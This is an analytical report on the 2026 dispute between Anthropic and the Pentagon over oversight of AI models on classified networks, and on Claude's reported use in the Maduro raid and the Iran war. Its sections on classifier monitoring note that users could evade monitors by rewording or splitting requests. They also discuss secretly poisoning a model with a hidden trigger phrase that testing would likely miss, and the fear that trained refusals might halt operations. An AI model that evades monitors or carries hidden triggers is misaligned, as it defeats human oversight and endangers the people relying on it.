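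An analyst on an air-gapped network might never type a prompt. She might select messages in the integrator's software and press a button marked "Summarize". The software adds its own instructions and sends the text to the model, perhaps as separate requests to translate the messages, list the names and write the summary. Every record stays inside the network, and even an engineer with access to all of the model's traffic might find only fragments of her task.

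The table compares what the developer can learn, assuming that it has no staff inside the air-gapped network.

| | Public service | IL5 cloud | Air-gapped network run by an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Requests and answers, from its own logs | Only what the contract lets it review | Nothing directly |
| Volume | Exact figures | Usually known from billing and operating records | At most, totals that the host or integrator reports |
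| User | Account details, which may be false | The agency, and perhaps the person | Perhaps the customer organization |
| Purpose | Whatever the request reveals | Whatever the request reveals, if the developer may read it | Whatever officials or contractors choose to share |
| Result | The answer, but not what the user does with it | The answer, if the developer may read it, but not what the user does with it | Nothing directly, though users may report faults |

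### Anthropic's sworn account

Anthropic's evidence closely matches the last column. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes sworn testimony that the company has no "ongoing access to models" after a partner deploys them for military operations. It also can't operate or access any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (A probe is a tool that examines a model's internal activity as it runs.) Anthropic has no "direct visibility into how the model is being used" and can't enforce its usage policy there. It can influence the model only before deployment.

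Claude Gov includes a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the monitor can't intervene or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Evidence of a breach might therefore exist inside the network, where only the military and its contractors could examine it. It is unclear whether they review the scores.

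Anthropic's account of being cut off from its own model is credible, although the company had a strong motive to give it, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable Claude during operations. Ramasamy had spent six years at AWS, where he oversaw AI deployments for government customers, some in classified settings. The court found that the government had offered no evidence to rebut Anthropic's, and the government backed away from the claim that the company had backdoor access. The account is also awkward for Anthropic, because it means the company gave up a great deal of business to keep two red lines it had no technical way to monitor.

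Anthropic's claim covers only "direct" visibility, and the company has other ways to learn about military use. When it announced its 2025 Pentagon award, Anthropic said the two sides would exchange "performance data, and operational feedback". The Intercept found that the contracts with all four AI companies also allowed the Pentagon to brief them on "operational missions and threats". Such briefings could give a developer a fair idea of what the military wants from its models, but not a record of how people use them.

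The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and employees with clearances have helped develop its models for classified use, according to Ramasamy. During the dispute, Anthropic offered "continuing support from our engineers" while the military changed suppliers.

Some news of operations reaches Anthropic. One of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon later held that conversation against the company. But when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a particular airstrike on Iran, he said he did not know.

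Customers are more likely to report refusals than misuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Customers have no similar reason to complain when a model performs a forbidden task. So although Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two red lines had not slowed the military down, that is poor evidence that the military observed them.

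### OpenAI's claim to verify its red lines

OpenAI claims that its arrangement would let it do something Anthropic could not, "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It plans to do this by running and updating classifiers and by keeping cleared employees "in the loop". The service was new, and OpenAI published no test results with the plan.

"In the loop" usually means that a person takes part in each decision. Under heavy use, OpenAI's employees could not examine every request. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* says their role is to "check in on the systems", which is more realistic but is much weaker oversight.

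According to The Intercept, the February 27 version of OpenAI's contract allows the company to embed engineers in "warfighting support settings" to help government employees install and use its system. Those settings include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. Engineers there could learn far more about the purpose of a request than anyone could from its text.

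But an engineer who helps people use a system has no obvious right to inspect how they use it. For example, fixing a targeting team's slow connection may not entitle the engineer to read the team's earlier requests. The contract's "System Oversight" section might grant such a right, but the government redacted that section.

A classifier can detect less, because it processes only the text of requests and answers. It would probably flag a request to compile political profiles of 10,000 named voters in Ohio, but OpenAI's red lines often depend on facts that the text does not contain.

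A user might ask a model to list every place a certain phone visited last month. This may be ordinary foreign intelligence work if the owner is an arms dealer overseas, but the ban on deliberate domestic tracking may apply if the owner is an American in the United States. The phone's identification code may not show which case applies, and the classifier has no access to the legal authority for the search.

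The limit on autonomous weapons is even harder to check, because it depends partly on whether a person actually exercised control. If the model ranks ten targets, its answer is the same whether an officer spends an hour checking the list or approves it in two seconds. Any strike happens later, in another system, and the classifier receives no record of it.

Patterns across many requests can supply some of the missing information. If requests arrive every two seconds throughout the night, software is probably sending them, and OpenAI could ask who reviews the answers. OpenAI would need logs with times and user identities to notice this, and then someone who could explain the mission.

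### Twenty forbidden requests in a million

Forbidden requests are probably rare, which makes them hard to find even with an accurate classifier. In an invented example, military users send a million requests a day, 20 of them forbidden. The classifier catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| Invented example, one day | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
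| Forbidden | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 999,980 | about 1,000 | about 998,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,019 | about 998,981 |

Only 19 of about 1,019 flags are correct, or roughly one in 54. At five minutes per flag, review would take about 85 hours a day, the work of eleven people on eight-hour shifts. All of them would need clearances and enough knowledge of the missions to recognize a legitimate request. OpenAI could instead let the classifier block every request it flags, but that would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, some possibly urgent.

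A more precise classifier would help a lot. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of legitimate requests and still caught 19 of the 20 forbidden ones, it would produce about 119 flags a day, and roughly one in six would be correct.

Reviewers could also count flags by user. If all 20 forbidden requests came from one office, while the false flags were scattered among thousands of users, that office would stand out within a day. This works only if OpenAI can tell users apart, and requests sent through another company's software may all arrive under a single account.

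The 95% figure is generous, since it assumes the classifier can recognize nearly all forbidden requests from their text. A user who knows the rules could also reword a request or divide it into harmless-looking parts. Classifiers may still be a good way to find blatant or repeated misuse, and OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect than one where the developer receives nothing. But OpenAI claimed it could verify that nobody crosses its red lines, and even in this favorable example the classifier misses one forbidden request a day.

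### What cleared staff can tell their employer

Embedded engineers could supply much of the context that a classifier lacks. An engineer might notice, for example, that officers approve the model's target lists without reading them. But even a cleared engineer can't pass classified information to someone at their employer unless the recipient also has a clearance and an official need to know. The engineer could probably tell a cleared colleague on the same project, but perhaps not OpenAI's board, most of its safety researchers or the public.

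OpenAI's main remedy for a breach is to end the contract, but this could be difficult because the people who know about the breach may be unable to explain it to the people who can make that decision. OpenAI could reduce the problem by having cleared lawyers and executives with access to the project, and the Pentagon could agree in advance to release unclassified summaries of suspected breaches. The published excerpts of the contract mention neither measure. OpenAI also expects to join a Pentagon working group of AI developers, cloud companies and military officials, but the group's stated purpose is general discussion of capabilities, privacy and security.

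The word "independently" is also questionable, because the Pentagon decides who receives a clearance and who may enter its networks, and it can withdraw both. Anthropic made the same point about its own cleared engineers, who can access a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision. An engineer who depends on a military command for access and works beside its officers every day may hesitate to report them.

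A developer could learn the purpose of a sensitive request if users had to declare it beforehand. Emil Michael testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested something similar in December 2025, when they said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He treated this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that nobody at the company had asked for such a role during the negotiations, AIChief reported.

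Whichever account is right, the Pentagon is unlikely to accept having to tell a supplier about an operation in advance. A supplier may also have reasons to avoid knowing or controlling too much. Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models helped it persuade the California court that it was not a potential saboteur. OpenAI says that it runs and updates the safeguards around its models, so it could find that defense harder to make in a dispute with the Pentagon.

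## Whether the developer can alter or switch off a deployed model

A developer that can't see how the military uses its model might still be able to interfere with it. The Pentagon gave this fear as its reason for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. Two federal courts have since reviewed that decision. The dispute involved four powers that the participants did not always keep apart:

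- stopping a model while the military is using it;
- altering a model while it is in use;
- shaping the next version through training; and
- declining to supply a next version.

Strong evidence indicates that Anthropic can't stop or alter Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, but it can shape the next version or decline to supply one. The courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could lawfully treat the company as a security risk.

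### Stopping or altering a running model

The Pentagon's case began with a four-page memorandum of March 2, 2026, by Emil Michael, its chief negotiator with Anthropic. Michael cited the company's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and warned that it could "disable its technology" or change the model's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed a red line. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the Pentagon's records to explain how Anthropic could technically do any of this.

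Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy contradicted the memorandum under oath. Anthropic stated in its April 2026 brief to the appeals court in Washington that there is "no back door or remote kill switch" and that staff "cannot log into a Department system to modify or disable a running model". A deployed model also cannot drift, because it does not change with use.

Michael's point about weights and Ramasamy's testimony apply to different copies of the model, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic keeps the original and can retrain it at any time. Changes to the original don't affect the copy on a classified server, which is a separate file.

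In the California case, the government gradually dropped its claim about live interference. On March 17, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern".

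In the Washington case, Michael still listed ways Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, and he mentioned the company's cleared engineers. An engineer with access to a classified server could conceivably tamper with a model, but the Pentagon supervises that access and faces the same risk with any contractor's staff.

Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the classified systems and could have looked for a remote connection. The government had months to produce evidence of such a connection and did not.

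Anthropic might be able to switch off a deployed model indirectly, through its partners. AWS hosts Claude Gov and, according to the ownership disclosure in Anthropic's brief, holds at least a tenth of the company's stock. AWS could presumably shut down the servers if Anthropic asked, but doing so would endanger its own business with the Pentagon. Judge Lin's account of the government's evidence includes no such arrangement.

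Government customers, by contrast, can cut off access quickly. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks.

### Shaping the next version

Both sides accept that Anthropic shapes each version of Claude before delivery. The company trained Claude Gov to refuse less with classified material, so it could presumably train a later version to refuse more.

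The developer could make such a change openly or secretly. Suppose Anthropic tells the Pentagon that its next model will decline to choose targets unless a person reviews each one. The Pentagon can test the model, object to the restriction or keep the old version. Now suppose Anthropic secretly trains the model to give bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears. Nobody at the company would need access to the classified network, because the behavior would already be in the weights when the Pentagon installed them. Government lawyers called this kind of threat "model poisoning", and it became the center of their case in California.

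The Pentagon's main protection is to test each version before approving it. Tests are likely to catch a refusal that affects many ordinary requests, but a hidden trigger is much harder to find. If the trigger phrase appears in one of every million real requests, a test of 10,000 realistic prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. Michael's concern about the opacity of AI models is reasonable in this respect.

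The concern that a developer could alter or switch off a deployed model applies to every developer. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin added that many suppliers of defense software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. She also noted that the Pentagon's records did not cover its ability to test Claude before deployment, or why such testing would be inadequate.

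The government argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon could no longer trust it. Michael cited the company's insistence on its two red lines, its "increasingly hostile" statements to the press, and the executive's question to a contractor about a military operation. He also said Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations. Anthropic denied this and had offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations.

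Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly and kept its access. This is a good point about deliberate sabotage, but it only partly answers the Pentagon's broader worry, because a company might sincerely want to help the military and still train its next model according to its own view of what the military should do. However, Anthropic had stated its limits openly and for over a year had supplied models that the Pentagon praised, so there was little reason to expect it to start hiding restrictions in them.

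The government first told the California court that it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted its terms. It later said the danger of secret changes existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If the later statement is correct, agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not have removed the risk of hidden training or the Pentagon's concern about it.

### Declining to supply a new version

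A supplier can normally decline to sell its next product, and Anthropic never claimed a right to do more. If the company stops cooperating, a deployed model keeps working, but it gradually falls behind newer models and Anthropic no longer fixes its faults.

The government tried to limit even this power. Hegseth announced on February 27 that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. Hegseth had threatened three days earlier to use the Defense Production Act, which might have allowed the government to compel supply. The government never invoked the act against Anthropic, so the courts did not have to decide the question.

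The table summarizes the evidence on each power, for Claude on classified networks.

| Power | Pentagon's evidence | Anthropic's evidence | State of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a running model | Michael's memorandum and first declaration, without a technical explanation | Sworn testimony that there is no kill switch or remote login | The government dropped the claim in California |
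| Altering a running model | Claims about drift, back doors and cleared engineers | Deployed weights are static; engineers need the Pentagon's permission | No known route that bypasses the Pentagon and its contractors |
| Shaping the next version | New models are opaque and could contain hidden changes | The Pentagon tests and approves each version | Both sides accept that Anthropic has this power, but disagree about the risk |
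| Declining to supply a new version | Hegseth ordered up to six more months of service | Offers to help with a transition | Ordinary commercial power, which the government threatened to override |

### Two laws and two designations

Hegseth made two designations on March 3 under separate laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

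| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which other agencies can also use |
| Risk covered | That "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | That "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
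| Main steps required | Consultation, a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notice to Congress | A joint recommendation from two senior officials, notice to the company with 30 days to reply, and a written finding on milder measures |
| Court | Federal district court in California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Blocked on March 26, 2026, and set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |

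The 2018 law allows an exception to its usual order of steps when national security needs are urgent, and Hegseth invoked that exception in a single sentence. Anthropic did not receive the reasons for its designation until March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. In its brief, Anthropic argued that there could be no emergency, because the Pentagon had known about the company's restrictions for over a year and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

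Congress had foreign threats in mind when it passed the 2018 law. Its examples were Kaspersky, a Russian security software company, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic says the only previous public use of the law was against a Swiss company with ties to Russia. But the words "any person" are broader than "an adversary", which probably made the second designation easier to defend.

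### The California rulings

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that § 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Arguing openly about a contract does not make a company an adversary, even if the Pentagon finds the company difficult to work with.

She also found that the Pentagon had not followed the law's procedures. Hegseth declared that milder measures were unavailable, but the records contained no discussion of any. The Pentagon's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

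The timing made the official explanation look like a pretext. Hegseth publicly ordered the designation on Friday, February 27, and Michael completed his memorandum the next Monday. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in several sensitive areas. Judge Lin considered these actions inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

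Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. The government admitted that no statute authorized that ban. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

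### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an armed conflict. But they agreed to decide the case quickly. According to Anthropic's brief, they also asked both sides how Claude operates once deployed.

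At the May 19 hearing, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticized Hegseth's decision.

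Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, finding "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Their main reason was that Anthropic decides how Claude will behave each time it trains a new version, which the majority held counts as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive. The Pentagon therefore did not have to show that Anthropic was plotting against it or had a way into its networks.

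Claude's refusals can illustrate this reading of the law. If Anthropic trains a model to decline certain tasks, it affects the product's design. If the model declines such a task during an operation, the military loses the use of it at that moment. The law covers manipulation that would "deny" or "disrupt" the use of a product, and the majority reads it to apply even if the company intended no harm.

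According to Reuters, Katsas's opinion described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A trained refusal could have that effect without anyone at the company acting during the operation. Ramasamy's evidence about kill switches does not address this danger, but the Pentagon's testing does, at least partly, because a model that often refuses military tasks will probably also refuse them in tests.

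Anthropic had argued for a much narrower meaning of "manipulate". In the statute the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often interpret a general term in light of the more specific ones around it. Anthropic also cited a dictionary definition under which manipulation is subtle, devious or underhand. On that reading, a restriction that a company openly announces and the customer can test would not count as manipulation.

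The majority's interpretation fits the ordinary, neutral sense of "manipulate", as when an engineer manipulates a design. Its weakness is that it seems to cover every AI developer, since they all train their models to behave in particular ways. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

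The law also requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. How much these requirements protect suppliers depends on how closely courts examine the Pentagon's findings. The majority gave Hegseth considerable freedom. It held that he had stayed within his authority because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

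Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, evidently concluding that Anthropic did not meet it. Her view is closer to Judge Lin's reading of the 2010 law, under which a contract dispute is not sabotage.

The two courts' interpretations of "supply chain risk" are compatible because they concern differently worded statutes. Their findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority rejected that claim, even though the same official made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations.

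In practice, the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to exclude Anthropic. The § 4713 designation bars the company from supplying the Pentagon directly or as a subcontractor, and military contractors may not use its products in their Pentagon work. Those contractors can still use Claude in their other business, and other federal agencies can still buy it.

### The rehearing petition

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider the case or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. Anthropic argues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the majority gave the Pentagon almost unlimited power over contractors, with no need for evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings,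 including Judge Lin's. It warns that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic's case may have a better chance of one than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. He expects the court to rehear Anthropic's case, but it had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20, so the September ruling remained in force.

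The government has also appealed Judge Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two courts continue to disagree about retaliation, the Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

### Why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI appears to have more continuing control over its classified service than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. OpenAI says it runs the classifiers around its model and can update them. An update could change which requests the classifiers block, and a strict enough setting could block nearly all of them. Michael's warning about a supplier that could disable or alter its product during an operation therefore fits OpenAI's announced arrangement better than Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the same day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation.

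One explanation is that the Pentagon cared more about who had the right to forbid a use than about who had the technical means to block it. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, so the Pentagon could argue that blocking a lawful request would breach the contract. Under Anthropic's proposed terms, the company could have said that the contract forbade the use. This explanation fits the negotiations well, though OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safeguards weakens it.

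The Pentagon may also have more control over those safeguards than OpenAI's announcement suggests, because it decides who and what may enter its networks. If an update caused problems, the Pentagon or the cloud host could probably remove it. But the Pentagon had the same control over Anthropic's engineers, and Michael still considered them a possible risk.

In a leaked internal message of February 27, which Judge Lin describes in her judgment, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". If he is right and the classifiers rarely block anything the military wants to do, the Pentagon gave up little by accepting them. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company was losing, and nobody has published test results for OpenAI's classified service that could support or refute his claim.

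Dependence on a single supplier may also have mattered. While the military's most sensitive systems relied on Claude alone, losing it would have been especially disruptive. Adding OpenAI and others made a refusal by any one company less serious. Avoiding such disruption is a good reason to buy from several developers, but it does not explain why the Pentagon had to label one of them a security risk.

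After conceding that Claude was technically no riskier than other models, the government relied in California on its loss of trust in Anthropic. Judge Lin concluded that this was mainly a reaction to the company's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, accepted that the Pentagon had a legitimate security concern.

The difference in contract terms is probably enough to explain why the Pentagon preferred OpenAI. It doesn't explain the designation, because the Pentagon could have ended its business with Anthropic through ordinary procurement rules. Technical control doesn't explain either decision, since OpenAI says it has more control than Anthropic does.

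The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which trains every new version of its models and says it keeps changing the filters around them. If OpenAI used those filters to block an operation that the Pentagon considered lawful, Hegseth could cite the September ruling as grounds for excluding it too. He would still have to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, and in OpenAI's case one might be, such as ordering the cloud host to disconnect the filters.

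## What is known about use in military operations

Michael's fear that Anthropic might interfere in a military operation grew out of the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Eight weeks later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the military used Claude in that war too. Most of what is publicly known about both cases comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, many of whom had a stake in the dispute over Anthropic's contract.

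### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces seized Maduro and his wife on January 3 in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. In February the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software (republished by To Vima, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to ThePrint's *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026).

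Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) gives a similar account, citing two people with knowledge of the raid. They said the military used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it, but Axios could not confirm what the model did. The military had previously used Claude to analyze satellite images and intelligence, so Claude may have done similar work that night.

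Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, adds that Claude appeared on the screens of officials who were monitoring the raid, but argues that it "played no meaningful role" in seizing Maduro. The distinction matters because a program can be open on a screen without influencing anyone's decisions. People at Palantir told him that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application, often to search data or make the program easier to use. But Palantir's staff have an interest in stressing their own software, and the percentage describes typical applications, not the one officials used during the raid.

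Anthropic would not comment on whether the military had used Claude in "any specific operation, classified or otherwise". The Journal noted that Anthropic's usage guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence. However, a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with the company's usage policy in all cases. Anthropic has no access to the military's logs, so it was probably relying on what its partners and officials had told it.

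### The disputed conversation with Palantir

The Pentagon's complaint was about a question Anthropic allegedly asked after the raid. According to a senior administration official in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been involved, in a way that implied Anthropic might disapprove because US forces had shot people during the raid.

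A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti that the subject came up at one of Palantir's regular check-ins with Anthropic, and that the Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. An official also told Fox News that the question had "alarmed" the executive. These accounts agree, but they all come from government officials describing a conversation between two companies.

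Anthropic called the story false. Its spokesman said the company had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". When Hegseth raised the issue at their February 24 meeting, Amodei denied that Anthropic had expressed any concerns to Palantir or even broached the topic "beyond standard operating conversations", in the words of Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

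These denials do not rule out a conversation about the raid. For example, an Anthropic employee could have asked on a scheduled call whether Claude had been running that night and whether it had worked properly. Anthropic could honestly call this a routine technical question, while a Palantir executive who knew about the contract dispute could take it as a warning. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its inquiry as routine. The exact words and the motive remain unconfirmed.

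Michael recalled on a podcast in March that, after the raid, he had wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation and left US forces at risk. He took the concern to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier. On January 12, nine days after the raid, Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". According to Albergotti, Hegseth was referring to Anthropic.

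If an Anthropic executive did have to ask whether Claude had been used, the company presumably could not find out on its own. The Pentagon's accusation therefore supports Anthropic's later testimony that it can't see how the military uses its model.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The war on Iran began on February 28, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The military kept using Claude during the six-month phase-out.

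The main system involved was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other classified data. The military uses it to find targets and plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it existed. That averages one target about every 86 seconds, but officers may have spent longer on each, because many teams work at once and the military may have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

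The Washington Post reported on Claude's role in the US campaign in Iran, and The News reprinted its account as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). According to The Decoder's summary, the Post found that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which directed the campaign, had used Anthropic's models for purposes including "target identification", as The Intercept noted.

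Defense One (2026) argues that people misunderstand Claude's role if they take these reports to mean that it chose the targets, because Claude is only one part of Maven. In a simplified example, an image-recognition program might find a building in a satellite photograph, a database might supply its coordinates and label it an arms depot, and a language model might write a short summary for an officer. It would be accurate to say that the system identified the building, but the language model would have added only the summary. The officer might also ask the model to rank fifty such buildings, and the military might use its ranking to choose which ones to strike first. The Post's account, as The Decoder summarizes it, does not establish which of these uses is closer to what happened in Iran.

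According to Scientific American, Claude summarizes information for the Pentagon but "can't pull a trigger". This is probably accurate, but a summary can still influence an officer who has little time to check the source material.

It is well established that the military used Claude in some way in the campaign. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed plans to replace the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations. Amodei evidently knew about this use in general terms. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March he said it was a priority that US forces not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

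The reported uses do not clearly cross either of Anthropic's red lines, because a system that suggests targets to an officer is not a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic could not check how carefully the officers reviewed the suggestions.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported at least 175. Bloomberg later reported that at least 123 children were killed. The UN mission also found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

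The first explanation to emerge was an error in the target list. In a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted in March, people familiar with the strike said the school was on a US target list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site. One of them said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot.

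In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. They attributed the strike on an Iranian school to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarizes these findings, but its headline overstates them, since the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon had not published any conclusion.

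Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. This is the most direct public evidence that AI contributed to the strike, but it does not show that Claude produced or even processed the recommendation. If an old database entry still listed the school as a military building, Maven could have recommended it without using a language model. Claude might also have repeated the entry in a summary, or had newer information available and failed to point out the conflict. Claude's degree of responsibility would be very different in each case.

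Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir has an interest in this conclusion, but its reply and Bloomberg's reporting could both be accurate, because software that recommends a target from outdated records may be working as designed. Critics could answer that a targeting system should warn its users when records are old. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of target selection and how it checks the accuracy of the results.

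When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the Minab strike, he said he did not know. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports this answer and his statement that a human makes the final decision. He could hardly have known this about the Minab strike from Anthropic's own records, so he was presumably relying on Pentagon policy or what others had told him.

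Anthropic had refused to comment on Venezuela, so it could have known a great deal. This time Amodei, its chief executive, said that he lacked the information, more than three months after a strike that had drawn worldwide attention. His answer fits the company's sworn evidence, but it is also convenient, because Anthropic would face harder questions about its responsibility if it did know. His answer also doesn't rule out that a cleared Anthropic engineer had learned more but was not allowed to share it.

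People inside the Pentagon and Palantir are best placed to establish whether anyone sent data about the school to Claude, what the model answered, and whether an officer read the answer before approving the strike. A detailed public report on the strike might still omit these details if it treats Maven as a single system.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but by July it had neither released the results nor completed a related intelligence review on schedule, according to CNN reporting summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings on July 13. The Pentagon still had not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's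 *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

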